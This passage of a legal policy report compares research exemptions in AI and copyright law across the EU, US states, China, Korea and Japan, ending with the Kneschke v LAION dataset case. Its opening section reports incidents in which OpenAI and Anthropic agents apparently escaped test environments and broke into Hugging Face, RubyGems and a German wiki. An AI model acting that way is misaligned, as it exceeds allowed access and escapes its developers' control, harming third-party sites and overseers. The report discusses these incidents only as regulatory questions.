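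Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident "from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. By 31 July, Commission officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began two days later. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The procedure for opening formal cases, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August.

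The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, began by requesting information from developers. In the first round, it asked how they protect their models from security threats, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes that the Commission did not name the recipients. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), says there were more than thirty, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

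By October the AI Office was asking about the incidents themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the European Commission also convened a special meeting of its independent scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

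The Commission later asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company had made in response. Where the effects occurred matters for the Commission's powers, and at least one other incident had a clear European link. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* reports that OpenAI agents left about 18,000 messages on a German-language wiki for programmers, and that the EU was looking into the incident.

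On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had neither announced a formal case nor found that either company broke the law. Google disclosed a similar incident in September, but Bloomberg's report concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

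### Does an escape end the testing exemption?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can pursue these cases. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays the main statements. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping from a test.

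An anonymous Commission official took a different view, saying that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

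The comparison does not match the Act's triggers. A provider's duties begin when it supplies a system or model, and the Act has no general rule that they begin when the system or model causes harm. OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face, and it did not intend them to break in. The Act's rules on real-world testing are of little help either, because they concern planned trials of a system for its intended purpose.

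Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Soares interviewed, sees a parallel in EU product liability law, where manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. For AI, he asks whether it is enough that the developer did not want the model to escape, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

The Commission would have a better case if it focused on the developer's conduct before the escape. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The escape would then be evidence of poor precautions and would not itself have to count as a release. This approach also fits the Commission's view that the duties apply throughout a model's life.

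This theory works best for a model that was already on the EU market. The lawyers who object to it assume that the tests came before the models reached the market, but Faegre Drinker describes only one of OpenAI's two models as unreleased. For that model, the Commission would need a further argument. It might rely on a later release, if there was one, or on Pistillo's reading, but only if staff in the EU were already working with the model or its output. If only evaluators had used it, Article 2(8) would probably still protect the company.

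The Commission has already treated one testing incident as reportable. In May, OpenAI models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. Soares writes that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable too, but warns that future incidents may not be.

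Even if the Commission won, its power to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model would achieve little when nobody outside the company has access to it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut one model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators clarify which precautions they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the safety problems.

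### State laws on internal use

California's SB 53 avoids much of this dispute because it explicitly mentions internal use. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their models. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These duties apply whether or not the model is on the market.

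Illinois appears to regulate internal models less directly. According to Huxiu, its law covers development but ties the main disclosure duties to deployment. The law covers internal models through assessments of the risks of internal use and through yearly outside audits. New York's RAISE Act probably contains a duty similar to California's, since legislators rewrote it to follow SB 53 closely.

However, California's duty covers only catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Nobody has reported losses on that scale from the break-ins of 2026. A company could therefore have a framework that met California's requirement on internal use but did little to prevent a smaller break-in.

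## Exemptions set by developer, model size and audience in American and Asian laws

California, New York and Illinois all regulate developers of the largest AI models, but only New York's law has an exemption for universities. The other two laws still leave out nearly all academic work, because universities can rarely afford to train models large enough to be covered. China's rules depend on the audience and apply when someone offers generative AI to the public. These tests are easier to apply than the EU's test of scientific purpose, but they can miss a small and dangerous model, a company founded by former academics, or weights that anyone can download.

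### Compute and revenue thresholds

The three state laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

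California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which must also cover internal use. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds yearly outside audits for large developers from 2028. The main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois mention only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that ignored its duties would risk little.

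None of these laws has a counterpart to Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which exempts work in progress. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops a frontier model in the state.

The university's language model from the running example took 1.44 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold is almost 700 times higher. A rough calculation shows what reaching it would cost. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format developers normally use. If a training run achieves 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, reaching the threshold takes

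10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per hour, that comes to about $139 million. The university's own model would need 100,000 chip-hours and cost $200,000.

Even the larger of the original Apertus models used only about a fifteenth of the threshold. A university with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach it. A national supercomputer with 10,000 could reach it in nine and a half months if it ran nothing else. Academic work therefore falls outside these laws because of the price of computing power and the size of academic budgets. If those changed, no research clause would exempt it in California or Illinois.

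The revenue test counts all gross revenue, not only revenue from AI, so it protects universities less than it seems to. Stanford in California and Northwestern in Illinois each take in billions of dollars a year. If either trained a frontier model, it would immediately be a large frontier developer, while a well-funded start-up with no sales would not. Public universities in Illinois may not be covered, because the state's definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that it excludes state bodies.

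Many academic groups fine-tune a model that a company has published rather than train a large one from scratch. These groups are probably not covered in California and New York, where a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois definition is slightly looser. It refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold, which counts both the original training run and later changes. A court could read this as covering anyone who fine-tunes a model of that size, including a doctoral student. The narrower reading is more natural, but it would also exclude someone who spends a few hundred dollars removing a frontier model's safeguards.

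### What counts as deployment

All three state laws define deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Uploading the weights for free fits this definition, whether or not it is a commercial activity. The state laws are simpler than the EU AI Act on this point, although they apply to far fewer models.

In California, giving someone access to a model does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Illinois adds a third purpose, "researching" it. A developer in Illinois could give linguists access to an unreleased model to study how it learns, without publishing a transparency report. In California, the developer would have to argue that the linguists were evaluating the model.

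The extra word helps independent research but may create a loophole. A developer could release weights under a research-only licence to anyone who applied, and argue that the main purpose was research. Such a licence might postpone the developer's duties in Illinois, even if some recipients later used the model in products, whereas in the EU it can increase a provider's duties. The Illinois law does not specify whose purpose counts, or how a developer should check it.

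### What a size threshold misses

A model can be dangerous without being large, particularly in biology. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released as open weights in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula used earlier, or one forty-fifth of the state threshold. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data to make misuse harder, but no state frontier law required them to.

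American policy once took account of this difference. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the state laws that followed have a single threshold. These laws cover only models designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a specialised biology model might fall outside them whatever its size.

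General models have also become cheaper to train. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024 that rivalled leading American models of the time, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. Later developers can build more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the models that can do a given kind of harm.

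California's legislators accept in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. Until legislators act on those recommendations, developers of smaller models in California and Illinois are only "encouraged" to report critical safety incidents.

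New York tried a partial remedy by also covering models made by knowledge distillation, in which developers train a smaller model with the help of a larger one. Under the version of the law that legislators passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a distilled model counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. However, its maker had duties as a "large developer" only after spending more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a laboratory whose only frontier model was a $6 million distillation would not have had those duties. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, cites a forecast of about six American companies training frontier models by 2029 and about six more making costly distillations. Legislators removed the distillation clause when they amended the law in 2026.

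A compute threshold still has practical advantages over a test of purpose. A developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross the threshold, and outsiders can often make a rough guess from the model's size and training data. Nobody has to judge whether a company's motives are scientific. The duties above the threshold are also fairly light. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three laws, describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

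### New York's exemption for universities

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has had an exemption for universities since its first draft. The version introduced in the State Senate in March 2025 would also have required anyone planning to train a sufficiently expensive frontier model to publish a safety protocol before starting. Universities doing academic research were exempt from that requirement too, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

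The June 2025 text's definition of a large developer excluded accredited colleges and universities "to the extent that" they were engaging in academic research. A university could therefore still be covered when it sold access to a model.

Some universities opposed the bill despite the exemption. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported that a group of technology companies and academic institutions spent about $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against it, which may have reached more than two million people.

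Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amended law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. It also copies California's duties on internal use, but keeps an exemption for universities that California never had.

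The amendment, as printed by the New York State Assembly (2026), broadens the exemption by making the whole law inapplicable to a university's academic research on AI models. The 2025 text only kept the university from counting as a large developer. The amendment also narrows the exemption to colleges and universities "in New York state" and to research "regarding artificial intelligence models". A university in Massachusetts that trained a frontier model would have no exemption if the model operated partly in New York. Chemists at Cornell who trained a model to study molecules might also have to show that their work was research about AI models, not just research that used one.

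The amended law also exempts the Empire AI consortium, which gives New York's universities and research institutes shared computing power for AI. This exemption depends only on who does the work, not on whether it is academic research. Empire AI is the exempt body most likely to gain enough computing power to train a frontier model. If it trained one for a commercial partner, the law would apply at most to the partner. A university that did the same would have to argue that the project was academic research.

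### When a university model passes to a company

The 2025 text had a rule for models that leave a university. If someone transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the clause the same way in *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. The recipient did not need to have trained anything or spent $100 million.

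The clause applied only if the original owner kept no rights. Universities that license inventions to companies usually keep the right to use them for teaching and research. A contract that kept even this right could have prevented the duties from passing to the company. The university might then have lost its own exemption, since selling a model is hard to describe as academic research, but the company would have had no duties even though it would decide how people used the model.

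The amended text has no such clause. Like the Illinois law, it requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes. The developer thereby notifies the state of the sale, but the buyer does not become a developer. Under the amended definition, a frontier developer must have trained a frontier model itself, so a company takes on no duties by buying a finished one. If the buyer is already a large frontier developer, its safety framework must cover its frontier models, which probably include any it has bought.

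Suppose the university in the running example had spent $139 million training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company that had never trained a frontier model wanted to use the university's model for a hiring tool. The table compares the two versions of the example.

| How the model reaches the company | As passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The university sells all rights and keeps none | The company becomes the large developer | The company has no duties, because it did not train the model |
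| The university sells the rights but keeps a right to use the model for research | The duties probably do not pass to the company | The company has no duties |
| The university publishes the weights | The duties do not pass to the company | The company has no duties |
| The researchers found a company that trains a new model of the same size | The company becomes a large developer once it has spent $100 million on computing | The company is a frontier developer, but a large one only above $500 million in revenue |

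In the first two cases, the state could still argue that the university acted outside academic research when it sold the model. If that argument succeeded, the university would have to publish a transparency report as a frontier developer, and it would probably have many other duties because of its revenue. These duties would fall on the institution with the least influence over the hiring tool.

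The last row describes a spin-out, a company that researchers start to develop work they began at a university. Such a company can raise hundreds of millions of dollars from investors long before it earns that much from customers. Until then, it would have only the basic duties under all three state laws. If the university controlled it, however, the company would count as large from its first frontier model, because the laws add up the revenue of affiliates. Most spin-outs are independent, with the university holding a minority of the shares.

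### Research clauses in Colorado and Texas

Colorado and Texas passed broader AI laws that do not depend on compute. Colorado's, passed in 2024 and later postponed, concerned discrimination by high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, lending and housing. One of its two research clauses protected public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest if the researchers followed privacy law and the federal rules on human subjects. That clause could cover a study of a system already in use.

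Colorado's other clause closely followed Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act. It protected research, testing and development before a system was "placed on the market, deployed, or put into service", but not testing in real-world conditions. Colorado did not borrow the EU's definitions of "placed on the market" and "put into service", so a Colorado court would have had to decide for itself whether a university places a model on the market by uploading it. The question would rarely have arisen for a general language model, because the duties concerned systems that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as the hiring tool from the running example.

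The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has no general research exemption. It prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain harmful ends, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. The state's attorney general may not seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, so a safety researcher who deliberately trained a harmful model would not face one as long as nobody deployed it. Developers also have a defence if they discover a violation through their own testing, including attempts to break the system's safeguards. Companies can apply to test systems under state supervision for up to 36 months, with relief from some rules.

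The Texas act also has a rule that covers later uses of biometric data collected for research. The act exempts training AI on biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face scans, from the state's biometric privacy law, unless a system is used to identify a specific person. If someone collects an identifier for training and later uses it for another commercial purpose, the privacy law's duties and penalties apply, even without a sale or change of owner. Neither Texas nor Colorado has a similar rule for model weights.

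### The federal FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a national version of the state frontier laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four colleagues from both parties, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' compute threshold, and its definitions do not exclude anyone for doing research. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers every section of the bill and mentions no exemption for research or universities. Like the California and New York laws, the bill does not count access to a model as deployment if the main purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model.

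The FRONTIER Act's main innovation is a spending test. A large frontier developer would need to have had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds would be $5 billion and $10 billion. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, argued that linking coverage to research spending would spare smaller innovators (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

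This test identifies well-funded spin-outs better than the states' $500 million revenue test. But a developer has to meet both conditions, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion on research and sold nothing would not count as large. It would still have the basic duties of a frontier developer, including publishing a transparency report when it releases a model. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend its development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that would apply directly to research at any level of revenue.

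The bill would let an official at the Department of Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. When raising them, the official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are mostly a reason to lower the thresholds, because they let a smaller training run produce an equally capable model. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise them, because they bring more small developers above the thresholds. The official could therefore adjust for cheaper chips but not for better algorithms.

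The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risk, and the summary names the three state laws as its targets. New York's exemption for universities would then lose its purpose, and a New York university that trained a frontier model would have federal duties. Congress has not yet passed the bill. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and, because of the break-in at Hugging Face, new language on containing models. But efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors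 will have to reintroduce it.

### China's public-service trigger

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The April 2023 draft did not contain this exclusion.

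The exclusion depends on the audience, so researchers do not have to prove a scientific purpose. A company training a chatbot to launch next year is exempt for now, and so is a university that will never launch one. The exclusion also covers use inside an organisation, so a Chinese developer whose engineers rely on an unreleased coding agent has no duties under the Measures for that agent, whatever its size.

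Duties begin when the service opens to the public. The provider must label generated content, handle complaints and act against illegal output. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include most public chatbots, must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The rules on algorithms give them ten working days after launch to file. In practice, generative AI services also need to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. The provider applies through the administration's provincial office and submits its assessment, test questions and a list of blocked keywords. A company that only connects its app to a registered model can use a simpler procedure.

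The registration can involve checks on work done at the research stage. TC260-003, a technical document that Chinese authorities issued in February 2024, requires providers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. They must also put at least 1,000 test questions to the model and get acceptable answers to 90% of them. If a company turned the university's language model into a public chatbot in China, the company would need access to data that the university had collected while exempt.

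The hiring tool might never come under the Measures, because it ranks applicants rather than generating content and the company sells it to employers, not to the public. Other Chinese laws would still apply, including the privacy law's requirement that automated decisions be transparent and fair. Even so, a model used by banks, employers and government offices can affect millions of people without being offered to them directly.

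Open weights create a larger gap. A laboratory that uploads a model's weights but runs no chatbot does not generate content for anyone, so on a plain reading it provides no service. Whoever downloads the model and opens a service to the public in mainland China becomes the provider. This places the duties on the operator, who knows how people use the service, but it leaves nobody responsible when someone runs the model privately to write malicious software or when a service operates only abroad. Export controls on weights are a separate matter.

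### Ethics review before release

Chinese researchers are subject to a separate system of ethics review even before release. The Ministry of Science and Technology and other bodies issued the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which took effect on a trial basis on 1 December 2023. The measures cover research that involves human participants or their personal data, experiments on animals, and other work that may create ethical risks for health, the environment or public order. Institutions working in AI must set up a review committee if their research involves sensitive ethical questions.

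A researcher applies to the committee before starting. The committee must have at least seven members and normally decides within 30 days. For a short list of riskier work, outside experts then review the project again. Three items on the list concern AI:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
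- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

A university project on persuasive chatbots could therefore need two approvals even though the generative AI measures did not apply to it. In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed further ethics rules specifically for AI.

In China, ethics committees decide which research is dangerous before the work begins, and product rules apply only once a service is offered to the public. This addresses one of Wernick and Meding's objections to the EU AI Act, that product rules are poorly suited to making that decision. But institutions largely review their own projects, and must first recognise that a project is sensitive. A committee that approves a study of how models learn may also have no reason to consider how others could use the weights after publication.

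### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has no general research exemption and excludes only AI for national defence or security. Its duties fall on AI business operators, which either develop AI and provide it to others or use a developer's AI in their own products and services. A university that keeps its model in the laboratory has no duties because it doesn't provide the model to others. Duties can begin when an operator provides AI to a business customer, so the act covers more than China's generative AI measures do.

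The act combines this test with others. Operators of high-impact AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan decisions, must manage risks, explain results and provide human oversight. Further safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that also meet criteria in the government's decree. The company selling the hiring tool would have high-impact duties regardless of the model's size. The university's position after a free upload is less clear, because it has provided a model but may not be running a business. The EU has a similar dispute over commercial activity.

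Japan, by contrast, includes universities and research institutions among those with responsibilities under its 2025 law on promoting AI research and use. They should pursue research, spread the results and train specialists. The law's principles call for transparency in development as well as use. The government can study cases in which improper research or use of AI has harmed people's rights, and give guidance to those involved, including research institutions.

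Japan's law carries no penalties, so researchers there have little need of an exemption. The government can advise a university before a risky release and ask a spin-out to explain its actions afterwards, without first deciding whether the work was research or business. It cannot use this law to make either one change anything.

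## Research exceptions for training data and the commercial models built on it

The laws described so far regulate AI models and systems. Collecting training data usually means copying other people's work and often their personal details, so copyright and data protection law apply. In Europe, both contain rules that favour research, and a company that does no research can still benefit from them if a university or non-profit collected the data or trained the model.

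### The two text-and-data-mining exceptions

Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, trends and other information. The software usually has to copy the material first, and copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission. *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) created two exceptions to this requirement, which every EU member state had to add to its copyright law.

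Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works they have lawful access to and mine them for scientific research. Lawful access includes subscriptions and anything freely available online. Rights holders cannot opt out. Articles 3 and 4 are both mandatory for member states, but Margoni and Kretschmer, in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions*, call only Article 3 "imperative", meaning that a contract cannot override it. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* adds that institutions may store their copies securely for later research, including to verify results.

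Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine material for any purpose. It also requires lawful access, and the copies may be kept only for as long as the mining requires. More importantly, EU law lets rights holders opt out by expressly reserving their rights, which they must do in a machine-readable way for material on the public internet.

Neither exception entitles authors to payment under the directive. For Article 3, the European Union explains in Recital 17 that any harm to rights holders would be "minimal" because only bodies that carry out scientific research can use the exception. That assumption was fair when mining mostly produced papers and statistics, but it is harder to defend when the result is a dataset or model that companies can download and use.

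### Who counts as a research organisation

*What Is a 'Research Organisation' and Why It Matters* (Quintais, 2025) sets out the definition. The body can be a university, a research institute or "any other entity", but its main goal must be scientific research, or teaching that also involves research. It must also work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in its research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A start-up that pays dividends would normally fail this test even if its scientists did the same work as a university department.

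Under the recitals, research organisations keep the exception when they partner with private firms, and they may use a partner's technology to do the mining. However, a company with decisive influence over a research organisation, for example as a shareholder or member, must not get preferential access to the results.

The limit on preferential access works poorly for open datasets. If an organisation publishes its results to everyone on the same day, its sponsor gets no preferential access, no matter how much the sponsor paid or how useful it finds the results. The rule prevents a company from setting up an institute it controls and keeping the output to itself, but still allows it to fund a public resource that it intends to use commercially.

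Quintais also connects the definition to the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy that covers opt-outs under Article 4. A research organisation relying on Article 3 has no opt-outs to respect, and Quintais concludes that its mining is largely exempt from the Act's obligations. But he accepts that this changes when someone commercialises the model or places it on the market, so the dispute about free uploads matters here too. The Act's copyright duties do not directly apply to a body that only supplies datasets.

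Since 2014, section 29A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act has let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. This condition applies equally to universities and companies. The UK has no general exception for commercial mining like Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, so such mining usually needs a licence.

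The UK rule also explicitly makes it copyright infringement to pass the copy to another person, or use it for another purpose, without the owner's agreement. This protects authors when researchers hand over a folder of copied articles, but much less when they hand over a model, because the rule applies to the copy and not to what researchers built with it.

Senftleben, Szkalej and colleagues argued in their 2025 article *Towards a European Research Freedom Act* that the EU's research exceptions are fragmented and too restrictive, and that non-commercial conditions are outdated. They propose a mandatory, open-ended, EU-wide research exception, clearer rules on lawful access and a more flexible approach to partnerships with companies. This would help international teams share sources, which Article 3 does not clearly allow. It would also let more commercially useful AI training start under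 research terms, so it would matter a lot whether the law examined the later commercial use separately.

### How LAION-5B was made

The best-known test of these rules concerns LAION, a non-profit association based in Hamburg. Its members wanted to give the public large datasets for machine learning, partly because OpenAI had not released the data used to train CLIP, its model for matching images with text. In March 2022, LAION published LAION-5B, an index of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Each entry contains a caption and the web address of an image, but not the image itself.

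LAION started with addresses and captions from Common Crawl, an American non-profit archive of the web. It downloaded the images and used CLIP to check whether each one matched its caption. CLIP converts the image and the caption into lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, and their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

A higher score means a closer match. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team discarded pairs with English captions that scored below 0.28. LAION says it deleted the images after this check and kept only the addresses, captions and other metadata.

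Part of the money came from Stability AI, a London company that also paid for much of the computing power used to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway trained the first public version on subsets of LAION-5B, which took about 150,000 hours of processor time. Stability AI released the weights in August 2022 under a licence that allowed commercial use, and sold access to the model through its website. PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) reports that major technology companies also used LAION's data to train image generators. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after researchers found links to illegal images in it.

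### Kneschke v LAION

In April 2023, the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke found "heaps" of his photographs in a LAION dataset. He asked LAION to remove them, and it replied that it held only links. He then sued over one photograph, which LAION had downloaded in the second half of 2021 from a photo agency's website. The file was a watermarked preview that anyone could view, but the agency's terms barred automated programs from the site.

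The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It held that LAION had copied the photograph, but that section 60d of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 3, allowed the copy. The judges accepted that compiling a dataset might not produce knowledge by itself, but they counted it as scientific research because it was a step towards later discoveries and LAION had made the dataset available to researchers free of charge. The free release also made LAION's purpose non-commercial, regardless of what other people did with the data.

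Kneschke argued that an AI company had influenced LAION by financing the dataset, and that two of LAION's members worked for the company. He also produced a 2021 chat in which a LAION co-founder apparently agreed to give a company early access to a smaller dataset for $5,000. The court did not decide whether such a promise counted as preferential access, because Kneschke also had to prove decisive influence, and neither the jobs nor the money was enough to prove it.

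LAION would probably have lost under section 44b, the German version of Article 4. The judges thought the agency's terms were likely a valid opt-out even though they were in ordinary language, because suitable software could process them. They did not have to decide this point, since the research exception was enough for LAION to win.

The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and relied on both exceptions. Its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), describes creating the dataset as a methodical and verifiable process belonging to applied research. The court found that no private company had decisive influence over LAION. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reproduces a statement from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, reports that the appeal judges saw commercial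 use as inherent in an open-source approach, where everyone can use the results.

The appeal court disagreed with the lower court about the opt-out under section 44b, holding that Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could reliably interpret the agency's wording. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* notes that the wording did not expressly mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to work out that the ban included it.

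If the ruling on section 44b is correct, LAION did not need to be a research organisation, and a company could have built the same index in 2021. That may no longer be true for new datasets, since language models can now read an opt-out written in a website's terms. Better AI may therefore make the research exception more valuable, because these opt-outs will block more commercial mining while research organisations can continue to ignore them.

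Kneschke took the case to the Federal Court of Justice (Preiss, 2025, *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals*). At the hearing on 3 September 2026, his lawyer argued that mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining. Kneschke's objection seems weak, since LAION repeated that comparison billions of times to build a single dataset.

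According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that the case concerned only the dataset, not any later training. He also said the court would have to refer open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice, which could delay a final ruling for a long time. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German court's decision.

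### The data laundering charge

Critics of arrangements like LAION's call them data laundering. In his 2022 essay *AI Data Laundering*, the writer Andy Baio argued that technology companies let academic and non-profit partners collect data and train models, then build commercial products on the results while avoiding much of the accountability. In the LAION case, authors could not stop the non-profit from copying their work, and a company that had helped to pay for the dataset benefited from a model trained on it. The criticism applies even when researchers sincerely want open data, because their work can have the same effect.

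The usual reply is that the research exception covers only the research organisation's own copying. LAION-5B contains links to pictures, so a company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them again. That is a new act of copying, which Article 3 does not cover. The company needs a licence or another exception, normally Article 4, which requires it to respect valid opt-outs.

Both Hamburg courts treated compiling a dataset separately from training a model and from what the model produces. The lower court reasoned that nobody compiling a dataset can foresee how well the training will work or what the finished model will produce. It said almost all data mining would be illegal if possible future competition with artists made the first copy unlawful. That is a good reason not to judge researchers by everything others might do with their work. But it means the law can protect artists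 from a competing product only if it examines a later step.

| Step | What the courts decided about it in Kneschke v LAION | What a company would need for this step |
|---|---|---|
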